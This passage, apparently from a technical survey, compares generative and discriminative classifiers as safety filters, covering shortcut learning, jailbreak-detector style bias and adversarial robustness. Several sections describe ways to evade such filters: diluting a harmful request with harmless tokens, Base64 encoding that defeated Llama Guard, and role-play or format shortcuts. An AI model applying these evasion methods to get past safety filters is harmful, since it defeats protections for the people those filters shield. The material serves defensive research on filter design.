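A discriminative classifier's loss on an example is −log p, where p is the probability it gives the correct label. The gradient of this loss with respect to the log-odds has size 1 − p, which determines how strongly the example changes the network. At the start of training, p is about 0.5, so the gradient is also about 0.5. If a shortcut raises p to 0.98, the gradient falls to 0.02 and the example has almost no further influence, even if the network has learned only the shortcut from it.

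The remaining gradient comes from the few examples on which the shortcut fails. A large network can memorise these one by one without learning what they have in common. Li and colleagues argue that this is why discriminative classifiers have high average accuracy but poor worst-group accuracy.

A generative classifier, by contrast, still gets a gradient from ordinary examples and keeps learning from them, because most of a comment's words are hard to predict even when the model is told that the comment is toxic and mentions Muslims.

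Li and colleagues checked this on CivilComments by measuring the size of the gradient across all the network's parameters. They compared toxic comments that mention Black people, which they treated as the minority group, with a majority group. In the discriminative model, the majority's gradient soon vanished, while the minority's started high and eventually decayed too. In the generative model, the two gradients were about the same size and grew slightly during training. This confirms that the generative model kept learning from both groups. It doesn't show that the model was learning about toxicity, because predicting a comment's topic and spelling also produces gradients.

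### The generative classifier's results

For the main comparison, Li and colleagues trained a class-conditional language model with 42 million parameters and an architecture similar to Meta's Llama models. The standard classifier was an encoder with DistilBERT's architecture and 67 million parameters. Both were trained from random weights, without pretraining.

They also assumed that an operator would not know in advance which shortcut would fail. They therefore chose training settings and stopping points using validation data from the same distribution as the training data, without looking at accuracy on the identity groups. They gave toxic and harmless comments equal weight when choosing the final model.

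The comparison included three discriminative methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts. Learning from Failure trains one network to rely on shortcuts, then trains a second network with more weight on the examples the first gets wrong. Just Train Twice trains one classifier, then trains another on data that repeats the first one's high-loss examples. Class rebalancing samples toxic and harmless examples equally often.

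| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard encoder | 90.6% | 53.3% |
| Learning from Failure | 87.9% | 49.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 89.2% | 55.6% |
| Class rebalancing | 90.1% | 58.1% |
| Generative classifier | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier had the best worst-group accuracy, 8.1 points above the standard encoder and 3.3 points above class rebalancing. The 3.3-point lead is small for this benchmark, because worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.6 points when Koh and colleagues repeated standard training with five random seeds.

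Generative classifiers built on diffusion models also did best on four image datasets, on some of them by a much wider margin. On a set of bird photographs in which the background is the shortcut, worst-group accuracy was 79.4 percent, against 32.2 percent for the standard classifier, and average accuracy was 96.8 percent against 88.8. On images of cells from a hospital that was not in the training data, accuracy was 90.8 percent against 78.3. CivilComments was the only text dataset of the five, and the only one on which the generative classifier lost more than about one point of average accuracy.

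Li and colleagues trained many versions of each classifier with different settings and plotted average accuracy against worst-group accuracy. On CivilComments, the generative versions had higher worst-group accuracy than discriminative versions with the same average accuracy. Enlarging the generative model from 15 to 42 million parameters improved both measures, so an even larger one might sacrifice less average accuracy.

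### Is it the objective or the network?

The encoder and the language model differ in both architecture and training objective. To separate the effects of these two differences, Li and colleagues trained the same autoregressive network in three ways.

| Training objective | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the label from the text, p(y\|x) | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| Predict the text, then the label, p(x) and p(y\|x) | 91.7% | 35.4% |
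| Predict the text from the label, p(x\|y) | 79.8% | 61.4% |

With the same architecture, generative training raised worst-group accuracy by 25.7 points. The label-last model in the middle row tests whether the gain comes from learning to model text in general, which pretraining might provide. Label-last training made no difference, so Li and colleagues rejected that explanation. On their evidence, the gain requires learning how the words depend on the class.

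But the same table also shows a large effect from the choice of network. The discriminative encoder and the discriminative autoregressive network share the standard objective, yet they differ by 17.6 points in worst-group accuracy, more than twice the generative classifier's lead over the encoder. An operator choosing between real systems would compare the generative classifier with the best available discriminative one, and the generative classifier's advantage in that comparison is modest.

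Pretraining further reduces the generative classifier's advantage. Koh and colleagues' pretrained DistilBERT with equal sampling beats Li and colleagues' generative classifier in both average accuracy (89.8 against 79.8 percent) and worst-group accuracy (69.2 against 61.4 percent). The comparison is unfair to the generative model, which had to learn English from the comments. Still, few operators would build a filter without pretraining, and Li and colleagues tested a pretrained discriminative classifier only on images, where pretraining helped but did not close most of the gap with the generative classifier.

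Li and colleagues also see an advantage in generative classifiers because they can be trained without knowing which shortcuts to avoid. Newer discriminative methods can find shortcuts automatically. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns as short yes-or-no tests that a computer can run on any text. They kept the patterns associated with a label and edited each one out of sample texts to see whether the classifier's predictions changed. They then balanced the training data across the patterns the classifier used. On CivilComments, this method reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1 percent without identity labels, matching an earlier method that used them.

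### What ten points of average accuracy cost

About 88.6 percent of the comments in the CivilComments test data are harmless, so a filter that never flags anything would be right that often. (The figure comes from two models in Kasa and colleagues' 2026 paper whose scores match those of a classifier that calls every comment harmless.) The generative classifier's average accuracy was lower, at 79.8 percent, which means it produced many false alarms. The lower accuracy doesn't make it worse than a filter that flags nothing, because such a filter is useless.

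The published accuracies don't show how many of the classifier's errors were false alarms and how many were missed toxic comments, but they do limit the possible false-positive rate. The classifier must have flagged between 10 percent of harmless comments, if it caught no toxic ones, and 23 percent, if it caught them all. At the same recall, its false-positive rate is about 12 percentage points higher than the standard encoder's.

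Suppose the generative classifier caught 70 percent of toxic comments and the encoder 55 percent. Their average accuracies would then imply false-positive rates of about 19 and 5 percent. In traffic where one text in 100 is harmful, the generative classifier would raise about 27 false alarms for every harmful text it caught, and the encoder about nine. An operator who blocks text automatically could hardly accept the generative classifier's rate, but the classifier might work as a first stage that passes flagged texts to a more accurate filter.

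Part of the difference may come from the prior. For text, Li and colleagues describe choosing the class token with the lower total loss, which treats toxic and harmless comments as equally common. With the true base rate, the log prior odds would be about −2, and the classifier would flag fewer comments. Average accuracy would probably rise and accuracy on toxic groups would fall. So a discriminative classifier might get some of the generative classifier's worst-group advantage by using a lower threshold. The class-rebalanced encoder, a partial check on this, gained only 4.8 points.

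Worst-group accuracy is not enough to compare the two classifiers because it depends on the threshold and, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge, weights missed harm and false positives equally. A better comparison would set both classifiers to the same overall false-positive rate and report recall and false positives for each group. The measure that Borkan and colleagues applied to Perspective would also help, since it compares scores across groups without a threshold.

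### Core, shortcut and noise

To understand when a generative classifier avoids a shortcut, Li and colleagues turned to artificial data with two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each example has three kinds of feature:

- The core feature follows a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation σ.
- The spurious feature equals yB in 90 percent of examples and −yB in the rest, where B sets its size.
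- About a thousand noise features have nothing to do with the class.

They first set σ to 0.15. At this value, the core feature is almost always close to +1 or −1, so a classifier could use it alone and make almost no mistakes.

The generative classifier was Gaussian discriminant analysis with a shared covariance matrix. With unlimited data, its weights follow from the formula given earlier, Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). The core feature's means are 2 apart and its variance is σ², so its weight is 2/σ². Within a class, the spurious feature has a mean of 0.8B or −0.8B and a variance of 0.36B², so its weight is 1.6B/0.36B², or 4.44/B. The noise features get no weight, which leaves

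log-odds = (2/σ²) × core feature + (4.44/B) × spurious feature

The spurious feature is always B or −B, so it adds or subtracts 4.44 whatever the size of B. With σ = 0.15, a typical core feature contributes 89, and the shortcut is irrelevant. With σ = 0.6, it contributes only 5.6. If the shortcut then points the wrong way, the total is 1.1 on average, and variation in the core feature causes 37 percent of such examples to be misclassified. Discriminant analysis therefore gives most weight to whichever feature varies least within a class relative to the distance between the classes, so it avoids a shortcut only if the real signal is more consistent.

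Logistic regression behaves differently when there are more features than examples. Many sets of weights then classify the training data perfectly, and gradient descent approaches the one with the largest margin, which is the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. When B is large, the classifier can easily widen the margin by using the shortcut for the 90 percent of examples where it works and memorising the exceptions with noise features.

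In the simulation with σ = 0.15, discriminant analysis gave the spurious feature almost no weight with as few as 16 examples, and was equally accurate whether or not that feature predicted the correct label. The covariance matrix is not invertible with so few examples, so this result also depends on how the software handles that problem. Logistic regression gave the spurious feature substantial weight until it had thousands of examples. The two methods had about the same average accuracy, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the difference. When Li and colleagues raised σ to 0.6, discriminant analysis did worse than logistic regression, both on average and when the spurious feature predicted the wrong label.

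Using 32 training examples, they then varied B and the amount of noise and mapped which classifier did better at each setting. They call the result a generalization phase diagram, after the diagrams that show when a substance is solid, liquid or gas. With a lot of noise, the generative classifier did better on both measures because logistic regression overfitted. With little noise, logistic regression did better on both. In between, if the shortcut was strong enough, logistic regression was better on average and the generative classifier was better when the shortcut failed. The reverse split almost never occurred.

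Li and colleagues place CivilComments in this middle region based on the results, because nobody can measure B or σ for a collection of comments. The diagram therefore explains the outcome only after the fact. If the example carries over to text, a generative filter should resist shortcuts best when harmful text has consistent signs, such as slurs. The signs of harm in a veiled request are more like a noisy core feature, so the same filter would rely on the shortcut.

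### The opposite result

Kasa and colleagues objected to this example in their 2026 paper. It fits discriminant analysis with an exact formula, on data that suit it, but fits logistic regression step by step, so the comparison mixes the objective with the method of fitting. They repeated the experiment with two small neural networks of nearly equal size, trained by gradient descent. The discriminative network did better on average and on the worst group at every training size. The generative one fell to near-random accuracy as they added noise features. A pair of small transformers produced the same pattern.

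The generative network models each feature as a single normal curve, given the class and the preceding features, but the spurious feature has two peaks within each class. The model is therefore misspecified, which should favour discriminative training according to Liang and Jordan's analysis. Misspecification can't be the whole explanation, because discriminant analysis is misspecified in the same way and still did well with a consistent core feature.

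Kasa and colleagues compared an encoder, a label-first model (the kind of generative classifier Li and colleagues had used) and a label-last model on CivilComments. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

| Model | Encoder | Label-first (generative) | Label-last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million parameters, from scratch | 91.7% / 43.3% | 89.7% / 27.1% | 91.6% / 52.9% |
| 120 million parameters, from scratch | 91.9% / 42.2% | 90.0% / 36.7% | 92.1% / 54.0% |
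| Pretrained | 93.0% / 44.8% | 88.3% / 32.8% | 92.5% / 40.6% |

The generative classifier was worst on both measures at every size, and pretraining did not help it. Among models trained from scratch, label-last models had the best worst-group accuracy, at 54.0 percent. Li and colleagues had found label-last models no better than a purely discriminative model, and their version reached 35.4 percent. The training set-up can evidently change worst-group accuracy by almost 20 points with the same objective, so any single comparison is hard to trust.

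Kasa and colleagues also trained models with 3.3 million parameters. They report that the generative one had a worst-group accuracy of zero, which they describe as complete failure on the hardest subgroup. Its other scores are exactly what a classifier would get by labeling every comment harmless, and a masked model of the same size had the same scores. These two models had learned nothing useful about toxicity, so their failure is not evidence about identity shortcuts.

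The two teams chose their final models using different metrics, which may explain much of the disagreement. Li and colleagues gave the two classes equal weight, which favors models that catch toxic comments. Kasa and colleagues used weighted F1, which depends mostly on classifying the harmless majority correctly. Compared with Kasa and colleagues' largest generative model, Li and colleagues' was 10 points less accurate on average but 25 points more accurate on the worst group, as one would expect from a filter that flags more readily. The two papers also define some identity groups differently, and Kasa and colleagues ran each text experiment with only one random seed.

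Another of their experiments is stronger evidence against generative classifiers, because they controlled the shortcut. They had Claude Sonnet 3.5 rewrite film-review sentences in Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English while keeping the sentiment. In the most extreme training set, 90 percent of positive sentences were in slang and 90 percent of negative ones were Shakespearean. They then tested the classifiers on sentences with randomly assigned styles. The generative GPT-2 and the encoder BERT both had an overall accuracy of about 90 percent, but worst-group accuracy was about 27 percent for BERT and near zero for GPT-2.

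A perfect generative classifier would limit the damage from style. In this training set, slang is nine times as common among positive sentences as among negative ones, so style should add log 9, or about 2.2, to the log-likelihood ratio. It should add this only once, since the style is clear from the first few words. An imperfect model may keep counting the style as evidence with every further word, much as naive Bayes counts related words twice. A style runs through the whole text, so it can be overcounted more than an identity term, which may be a single token. For a safety filter, the more worrying shortcuts may therefore be things like role-play or an unusual format, which attackers and harmless users both produce at length.

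### Changing only the identity term

Worst-group accuracy compares different comments about different groups, so a group may score lower because the comments about it are harder to judge. Wang and Song (2026) avoided this in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* by changing only the identity term. They filled each of 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a test suite for hate speech classifiers, with the names of seven groups in turn. They then asked four current language models to label the sentences, which is a discriminative use.

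All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracies on hateful and harmless sentences) above 95 percent. But Hy4 Preview classified 10.5 percent of the hateful templates differently depending on the group named. It missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Giving the models HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not close the gap.

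By contrast, differences in false alarms mostly disappeared when Wang and Song compared identical sentences. The differences came largely from slurs that a group has reclaimed, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. So the problem in these models is missed harm, whereas the early version of Perspective mainly raised false alarms. An operator who tests a filter only on harmless mentions of a group would not notice the missed harm.

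This test would suit a generative classifier well because each token contributes separately to the log-likelihood ratio. Swapping one term would show how much of the change in the ratio comes from the term itself and how much from the words after it. Neither Li and colleagues nor Kasa and colleagues tried it.

### A jailbreak detector that learned style

Shortcuts in jailbreak detection can be harder to anticipate than identity terms. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (April 2026) trained a simple detector to recognise replies in which a jailbreak had succeeded. It applies logistic regression to word and phrase counts, which are scaled down for words and phrases that appear in many texts. The detector is easy to inspect because each word or phrase has one weight.

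The detector had mainly learned to recognise the style of a tutorial. None of the 50 features that counted most strongly towards a successful jailbreak named a kind of harm. Sixteen of them were typical of instructions, such as "start by", "here are" and "you should". Features that counted against a jailbreak included "unfortunately", which is common in refusals, and academic words such as "therefore" and "references".

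This caused both false positives and false negatives. The detector flagged one reply as a successful jailbreak even though the model had refused to help write a threatening message and had offered a list of resources for getting help. It also missed harmful replies written as stories or descriptions. Tutorial phrases were uncommon in the replies it was supposed to catch. Luo and Gowda searched for four of these phrases and found at least one in only 3 of 16 successful jailbreaks of one model and 1 of 4 of another.

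The labels may partly explain this. Luo and Gowda labelled the replies with automatic rules, one of which checked for harmful or instruction-like content. If that rule counted instructions as a sign of success, the detector would have learned to do the same. More careful labels might have produced different weights.

The learned style also transferred poorly between some models. A detector trained on replies from a small Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.95 on a larger Qwen model but 0.52, close to guessing, on Google's Gemma. A filter that has learned how one model phrases its answers may therefore stop working when the operator replaces the model.

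Switching to naive Bayes would not remove this shortcut. If "here are" is more common in successful jailbreaks than in other replies, naive Bayes also gives it a positive weight. A class-conditional language model would learn the same difference in frequency, and because a tutorial style runs through a whole reply, it might count the same evidence repeatedly, as GPT-2 may have done with Shakespearean English. Adding harmless recipes, repair guides and refusals with lists of resources to the training data would be a more direct remedy for either kind of classifier, because instructions would no longer be a sign of harm.

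## Generative classifiers under deliberate attack

Supporters of generative classifiers argue that an attacked input usually lies outside the distribution of real data, where a discriminative classifier has learned nothing and may give any answer. They expect a generative classifier to withstand the attack, either by classifying the input correctly or by assigning it a low probability under every class, which would alert the operator.

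Most of the evidence comes from images, and the best-known red-team tests of a text filter were of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are discriminative. In image research, an adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it but a person would not. Researchers usually limit either the change to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, or the total distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack.

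### A deep version of naive Bayes

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, tested the hypothesis with a classifier they call deep Bayes. The independence assumption of naive Bayes works badly for the pixels of a photograph, so deep Bayes adds a latent variable z, a vector of 64 or 128 numbers that can capture how the images in a class vary:

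p(x|y) = ∫ p(x|z, y) p(z|y) dz

Pixels are now independent only once both z and the class are known. Ding and Gimpel's latent variable for text plays the same role but is a category instead of a vector. The integral has no exact solution here, so the classifier estimates it from ten samples of z per class.

They built four generative and three discriminative models from these parts by changing which variable depends on which. Some have a bottleneck, meaning the image and the label are connected only through z. In one generative bottleneck model, the label and the image each depend only on z, so the joint probability is p(z) p(y|z) p(x|z). They also tested a Bayesian neural network, a discriminative classifier that averages the predictions of several randomly thinned copies of itself.

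The table gives robust accuracy against one standard attack by an attacker with full access to the classifier. The first dataset is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The second is the airplane and frog images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| Model | Digits, changes up to 0.2 | Airplanes and frogs, changes up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Generative, z determines label and image | 57.4% | 83.9% |
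| Other three generative models | 27.4–37.7% | 67.3–67.9% |
| Discriminative with a bottleneck | 18.3% | 4.2% |
| Other two discriminative models | 0.7–1.0% | 0.3–0.4% |
| Bayesian neural network | 12.0% | 19.7% |

The generative models were clearly more robust on both datasets, although they were less accurate on unaltered images of airplanes and frogs (89 to 92 percent, against 95 to 97 percent). The bottleneck also affected robustness. Under a second attack on the digits, with changes of up to 0.3, the discriminative bottleneck model had a robust accuracy of 19.7 percent, while no generative model exceeded 9.0 percent.

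Li, Bradshaw and Sharma also tried three rules for rejecting attacked images:

- The marginal rule rejects an image if −log p(x) is more than a set number of standard deviations above its average on the training data.
- The logit rule does the same with −log p(x, y), where y is the label the classifier chose. It can reject an image that looks realistic but is unlikely for that label.
- The divergence rule rejects an image if the classifier's output probabilities are far from their average for the chosen label. This rule also works with a discriminative classifier.

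The thresholds were set to reject 5 percent of unaltered training images. On digits with changes of up to 0.3, the logit rule caught 91 to 99 percent of the attacks that had fooled a generative classifier. On airplanes and frogs with changes of up to 0.1, it caught only 8 to 17 percent, not much more than the share of unaltered images it rejects.

An attacker who knows about the detection rule can also try to evade it. On the digits, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma found that attacks aimed more at evading detection fooled the classifier less often, and they concluded that an attacker could not defeat both the classifier and the rule at once. But their figures imply that, for the best generative model, the share of images that were both misclassified and undetected rose from 14 percent to as much as 22 percent. On images of airplanes and frogs, this share was 38 percent for that model and 70 percent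 for another.

The researchers tried two fully generative models on all ten classes of CIFAR-10, and both were right less than half the time. They therefore fitted generative classifiers to features from a pretrained discriminative network. Under attacks that made changes of up to 0.01, the pretrained network had a robust accuracy of 18.8 percent. A discriminative classifier on features from one of its middle layers reached 24.0 percent, while two generative classifiers on the same features reached 61.1 and 66.5 percent. With features from a later layer, the generative classifiers reached only 31 to 38 percent. These results suggest that the choice of layer could matter as much as the choice of classifier for a generative probe on a language model.

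### A nearly perfect model can still fail

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) proved in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* that a small Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution does not guarantee that a generative classifier will detect attacks. This divergence is the average difference between the log-probabilities under the true distribution and the model. For any positive limit on it, however small, there are data and a model that meet the limit and still let an attacker succeed on more than a third of inputs. Each attack changes the input only slightly, leaves its true label unchanged, and produces a confident mistake. The altered input is also at least as probable under the model as a typical real one, so a likelihood threshold would not catch it.

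Their proof constructs such a case from balls and shells in a high-dimensional space. Suppose there are 1,000 dimensions and two equally common classes, A and B. One in 10,000 points of class A lies inside a ball of radius 1, and the rest lie in a thin shell between radius 1 and 1.1. One in a million points of class B lies inside the ball, and the rest are much farther out. A point inside the ball therefore has a 99 percent probability of belonging to A.

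The model matches class B exactly. For class A, its only error is that it spreads the points evenly over the ball and the shell together. In 1,000 dimensions, the ball has only about 4 × 10⁻⁴² of their combined volume. The model therefore assigns the ball far less of class A than it should, and labels every point inside the ball as B with near certainty. So few real points fall there that the divergence is below 0.01 in either direction. But nearly half of all the data lies in the shell, within 0.1 of the ball, and an attacker can move any of those points inside.

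The theorem rules out a general guarantee but does not mean every generative classifier is vulnerable. It assumes specially constructed, high-dimensional data, and it concerns points that an attacker can move by any small distance, whereas text changes in whole characters or words. The underlying problem still applies to text, because a language model's average loss mostly reflects typical texts. The loss can be low even if the model is badly wrong about rare texts, and an attacker can look for those.

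### Robust on digits, broken on photographs

Fetaya and colleagues then tested real models, using normalizing flows, which are neural networks that can compute the exact probability of an image. They attacked the classifier and a likelihood threshold together. The first of their two attacks uses the model's gradients, and the second uses only its decisions. The ranges cover two versions of the model.

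| Measure | Digits (MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after generative training alone | 96.9% | 56.8% |
| Accuracy with an added classification loss | 99.0% | 83.2% |
| Real test images the threshold would reject | 0% | 21.4% |
| First attack succeeds undetected | 14–17% | 3–6% |
| Second attack succeeds undetected | 0% | 100% |

On photographs, the second attack always succeeded, even with a threshold strict enough to reject a fifth of real images. Testing with only the first attack would have made the same models look robust. Fetaya and colleagues criticise Li, Bradshaw and Sharma for testing natural images with only two classes and for leaving out the attack that broke Fetaya and colleagues' models.

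To find out why the models failed, they blended pairs of images from different classes in varying proportions. A good model should assign low probability to an even blend of two images. On digits it did, and the threshold accepted every blend for only 0.5 percent of pairs. On photographs, the threshold accepted every blend for all 1,179 pairs, and the model rated the blends slightly more probable on average than real images. The model had learned no low-probability gap between the classes, so an attacker could move from one class to another without passing through improbable images.

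### One bit of label in 866 bits of text

Fetaya and colleagues trace these failures to the training objective. Generative training rewards a model for predicting the whole image, and knowing the label helps very little with that. With ten equally common classes, the label provides at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information about the image, while their models use more than 10,000 bits to encode a CIFAR-10 image. A model can therefore almost ignore the label and still have a nearly optimal loss.

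The same calculation works for text. A harmful-or-harmless label carries at most 1 bit. If a language model's average loss is 3 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), its total loss on a 200-token text is 600 nats, or about 866 bits. Learning the label perfectly would reduce that loss by about 0.1 percent at most. The model could get the same reduction by lowering its loss on every token by 0.0035 nats, perhaps by learning more about punctuation. If 1 percent of the training texts are harmful, the label carries 0.08 bits on average.

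As in the earlier film-review example, small errors in modelling the text can also outweigh the evidence about the label. Here a 1 percent error in one class's total log-likelihood would shift the log-likelihood ratio by 6. Errors that affect both classes equally cancel out, but an attacker can look for texts where the errors differ between classes.

The argument also explains why the logit rule can fail. To be 99.999 percent confident in one of two equally common labels, a classifier needs a log-likelihood ratio of only 11.5 nats. Ordinary texts differ by far more than that in total log-probability, even at the same length, so a text paired with the wrong label doesn't look unusual. Fetaya and colleagues observed this on images, where likelihoods under the right label overlapped heavily with those under the most probable wrong label.

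One experiment used a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel, much as a language model predicts text token by token. With purely generative training, its accuracy was 25.5 percent on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would get 10 percent. Giving the label a very large weight in the loss raised accuracy to 85.8 percent but made the model worse at predicting images. GeDi's mixed loss involved the same trade-off on text.

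To test their explanation, Fetaya and colleagues placed the handwritten digits on backgrounds from CIFAR-10 photographs. This made the images much harder to model but left the digits as easy to recognise, and accuracy stayed at 98 percent. Blends of two images again became as probable as real ones. This supports the idea that the problem comes from detail unrelated to the label, which text also has a lot of. However, they report only the blending test on these images and no attacks.

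Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, used an image model even closer to a language model. It converts an image into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and predicts them in stages, from coarse to fine. They suspected it underused the label for the reason Fetaya and colleagues give, so they fine-tuned it to make images more probable under the right label and less probable under wrong ones. They also found that noise too faint to see could change 69 percent of an image's tokens and noticeably alter its likelihood. Averaging the likelihood over several noisy copies of the image improved accuracy.

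A text filter could have a similar weakness, because changing a word's spelling can change how it is split into tokens while leaving it readable to people. Chen, Inouye and Gao also did not find the robustness to changes in the data that other researchers had reported for classifiers built on diffusion models. Results for diffusion classifiers may therefore not extend to generative classifiers that predict tokens in order.

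### Diffusion classifiers as a defence

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) use one as a classifier in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*. They add noise to an image x at many strengths and have the model predict the noise given each possible class y. The average error should be lowest for the right class, because the correct label helps the model predict the noise. The error for each class approximates −log p(x|y), and Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each class.

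The full method first cleans the image by making it more probable under the model, without using a label or changing any pixel value by more than 8/255 (about 0.03). The table compares robust accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images under three kinds of attack: changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, changes of up to 0.5 in total distance, and slight spatial distortions. Adversarial training, the standard defence, trains a discriminative classifier on attacked images with their correct labels. The version in the table was trained only on the first kind of attack.

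| Method | No attack | Per-pixel limit | Distance limit | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 2.9% |
| Earlier generative classifier, JEM | 92.9% | 8.2% | 26.4% | 0.1% |
| Earlier generative classifier, SBGC | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% | 93.6% |
| Cleaning, then diffusion classifier | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 89.5% |
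| Cleaning, then discriminative classifier | 87.9% | 71.7% | 75.0% | 87.5% |

The full method did best against attacks under either of the first two limits. Its lead over adversarial training under the per-pixel limit is about 24 of the 512 images, but its lead on the spatial distortions is far larger. Adversarial training mainly protects against the kind of attack used in training, whereas the diffusion classifier wasn't trained on any attacks. A filter's operator can't know in advance which attacks will come, so the result on spatial distortions is the most encouraging one for generative classifiers.

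However, applying Bayes' rule was not enough to make a classifier robust. SBGC also uses a generative model to compute p(x|y), and it failed on every attacked image. Without cleaning, the diffusion classifier had about half the robust accuracy of adversarial training under the per-pixel limit. Once the images had been cleaned, a discriminative classifier did nearly as well as the diffusion classifier. Much of the benefit therefore comes from using a generative model to clean the input, which an operator could do with either kind of classifier.

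Chen and colleagues also calculated that a theoretically optimal diffusion classifier would have a robust accuracy of 100 percent, and they take this to confirm that accurate modelling leads to robustness. But their optimal model is fitted to both the training and test images, with their labels. It classifies an input by its closeness to these images, and a slightly altered test image remains close to the original. The result does not contradict the theorem of Fetaya and colleagues, which concerns a model with small errors.

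### Proofs that no small change will work

A defence that survives every known attack may still fail against a new one. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) therefore sought certificates, which are proofs that changing a given image by less than a certain distance, called the certified radius, cannot alter the classifier's decision.

They first proved a limit on how fast a diffusion classifier's output can change as the image changes. For the plain classifier, this gave an average certified radius of only 0.156, and the method could never certify a radius above 0.39. They obtained larger radii with randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and classifies each copy. If σ is the strength of the noise, the certified radius is

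R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here p₁ is a lower bound on the share of copies assigned to the most common class, p₂ is an upper bound on the share for any other class, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

Smoothing works with any classifier, but most classifiers do badly on noisy images. Diffusion models are trained on noisy images, and Chen and colleagues extended the diffusion classifier to handle them directly. The table gives the share of 512 CIFAR-10 images that the extended classifier labeled correctly with at least the given certified radius. The previous best method uses a diffusion model to clean the noisy copies and then a discriminative classifier to label them.

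| Certified radius | Diffusion classifier | Previous best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.2% | 76.6% |
| 0.5 | 70.7% | 64.6% |
| 0.75 | 54.5% | 50.4% |
| 1.0 | 38.2% | 37.4% |

These radii are small, since changing one colour value of one pixel from 0 to 1 moves an image by a distance of 1. The certificates also take a lot of computation. The most accurate version needed about a billion runs of the network per image. Another version needed about 100 million and certified 80.7 percent of images at a radius of 0.25.

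Diffusion classifiers have not replaced adversarial training. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), the competitive models on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, still rely on it. In that paper, diffusion models supply training images and features for a discriminative classifier, so they add no computation when the classifier is in use.

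### Harmless text can offset harmful text

The image results assume that an attacker can make only small changes, but someone attacking a safety filter can rewrite the whole message. A certificate based on pixel distance has no direct equivalent for such a rewrite. The new message may also be ordinary, fluent text, which a likelihood threshold would not flag as unusual.

Generative classifiers have a further problem with text because the log-likelihood ratio is a sum over tokens. Suppose a harmful request has a ratio of 12, and the same message contains 300 other tokens that are slightly more typical of harmless traffic and contribute −0.05 each. Together they contribute −15, which brings the total to −3. With equal priors, the probability of harm falls from almost 1 to about 5 percent, although the message still contains the whole request. This added text lowers the plain ratio, unlike the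 neutral padding in the earlier example, which mattered only because GeDi divides by length.

An accurate model of p(x|harmful) would avoid much of this. If harmful messages often include long innocent passages, those passages should be about as probable under the harmful class as under the harmless one, and so contribute almost nothing to the likelihood ratio. Naive Bayes cannot learn this because it ignores context. A class-conditional language model can, and a discriminative transformer can also learn that one harmful passage is enough to make a message harmful, but both need training examples that mix harmful and innocent passages.

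Early spam-filter research found naive Bayes and logistic regression filters both vulnerable to this kind of offsetting. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma cite the fragility of naive Bayes spam filters as a reason not to expect generative classifiers to resist every attack. They also cite work that made such classifiers more secure by modelling how attackers alter their messages, which they compare to adversarial training. An operator who does this needs examples of the attacks or assumptions about them, which removes part of the original appeal of generative classifiers.

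In the image experiments, attacks designed for one classifier often fooled others of the same kind, whether generative or discriminative, but were less effective against the other kind. This suggests that an operator could run one filter of each kind and block a message if either flags it, though this would cause more false alarms. It would help most against attackers who have practised on only one of the two filters, since someone who can test messages against both can search for a message that passes both.

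## Using the likelihood of a text to detect unfamiliar input

A filter sometimes receives text unlike anything in its training data, such as an encoded message, and its classification of that text may be unreliable. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Llama Guard on 100 harmful prompts in ordinary language, and it caught 72. It caught only 12 when they converted the prompts to Base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A filter that could detect unfamiliar text could abstain and leave the decision to a person or a stronger filter.

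A generative classifier can detect unfamiliar input using p(x), the denominator in Bayes' rule. This is the average of the text's probabilities under the two classes, weighted by the class priors. If p(x) is unusually low, the text resembles neither class. The marginal rule that Li, Bradshaw and Sharma tried on images works this way. A plain discriminative classifier estimates only p(y|x), so it doesn't provide p(x).

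### The same verdict on two different texts

Suppose a filter with equal priors judges two invented texts of 50 tokens each.

| | Ordinary text | Unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|
| log p(x\|harmful) | −150 | −400 |
| log p(x\|harmless) | −156 | −406 |
| Log-likelihood ratio | 6 | 6 |
| p(harmful\|x) | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| log p(x) per token | −3.0 | −8.0 |

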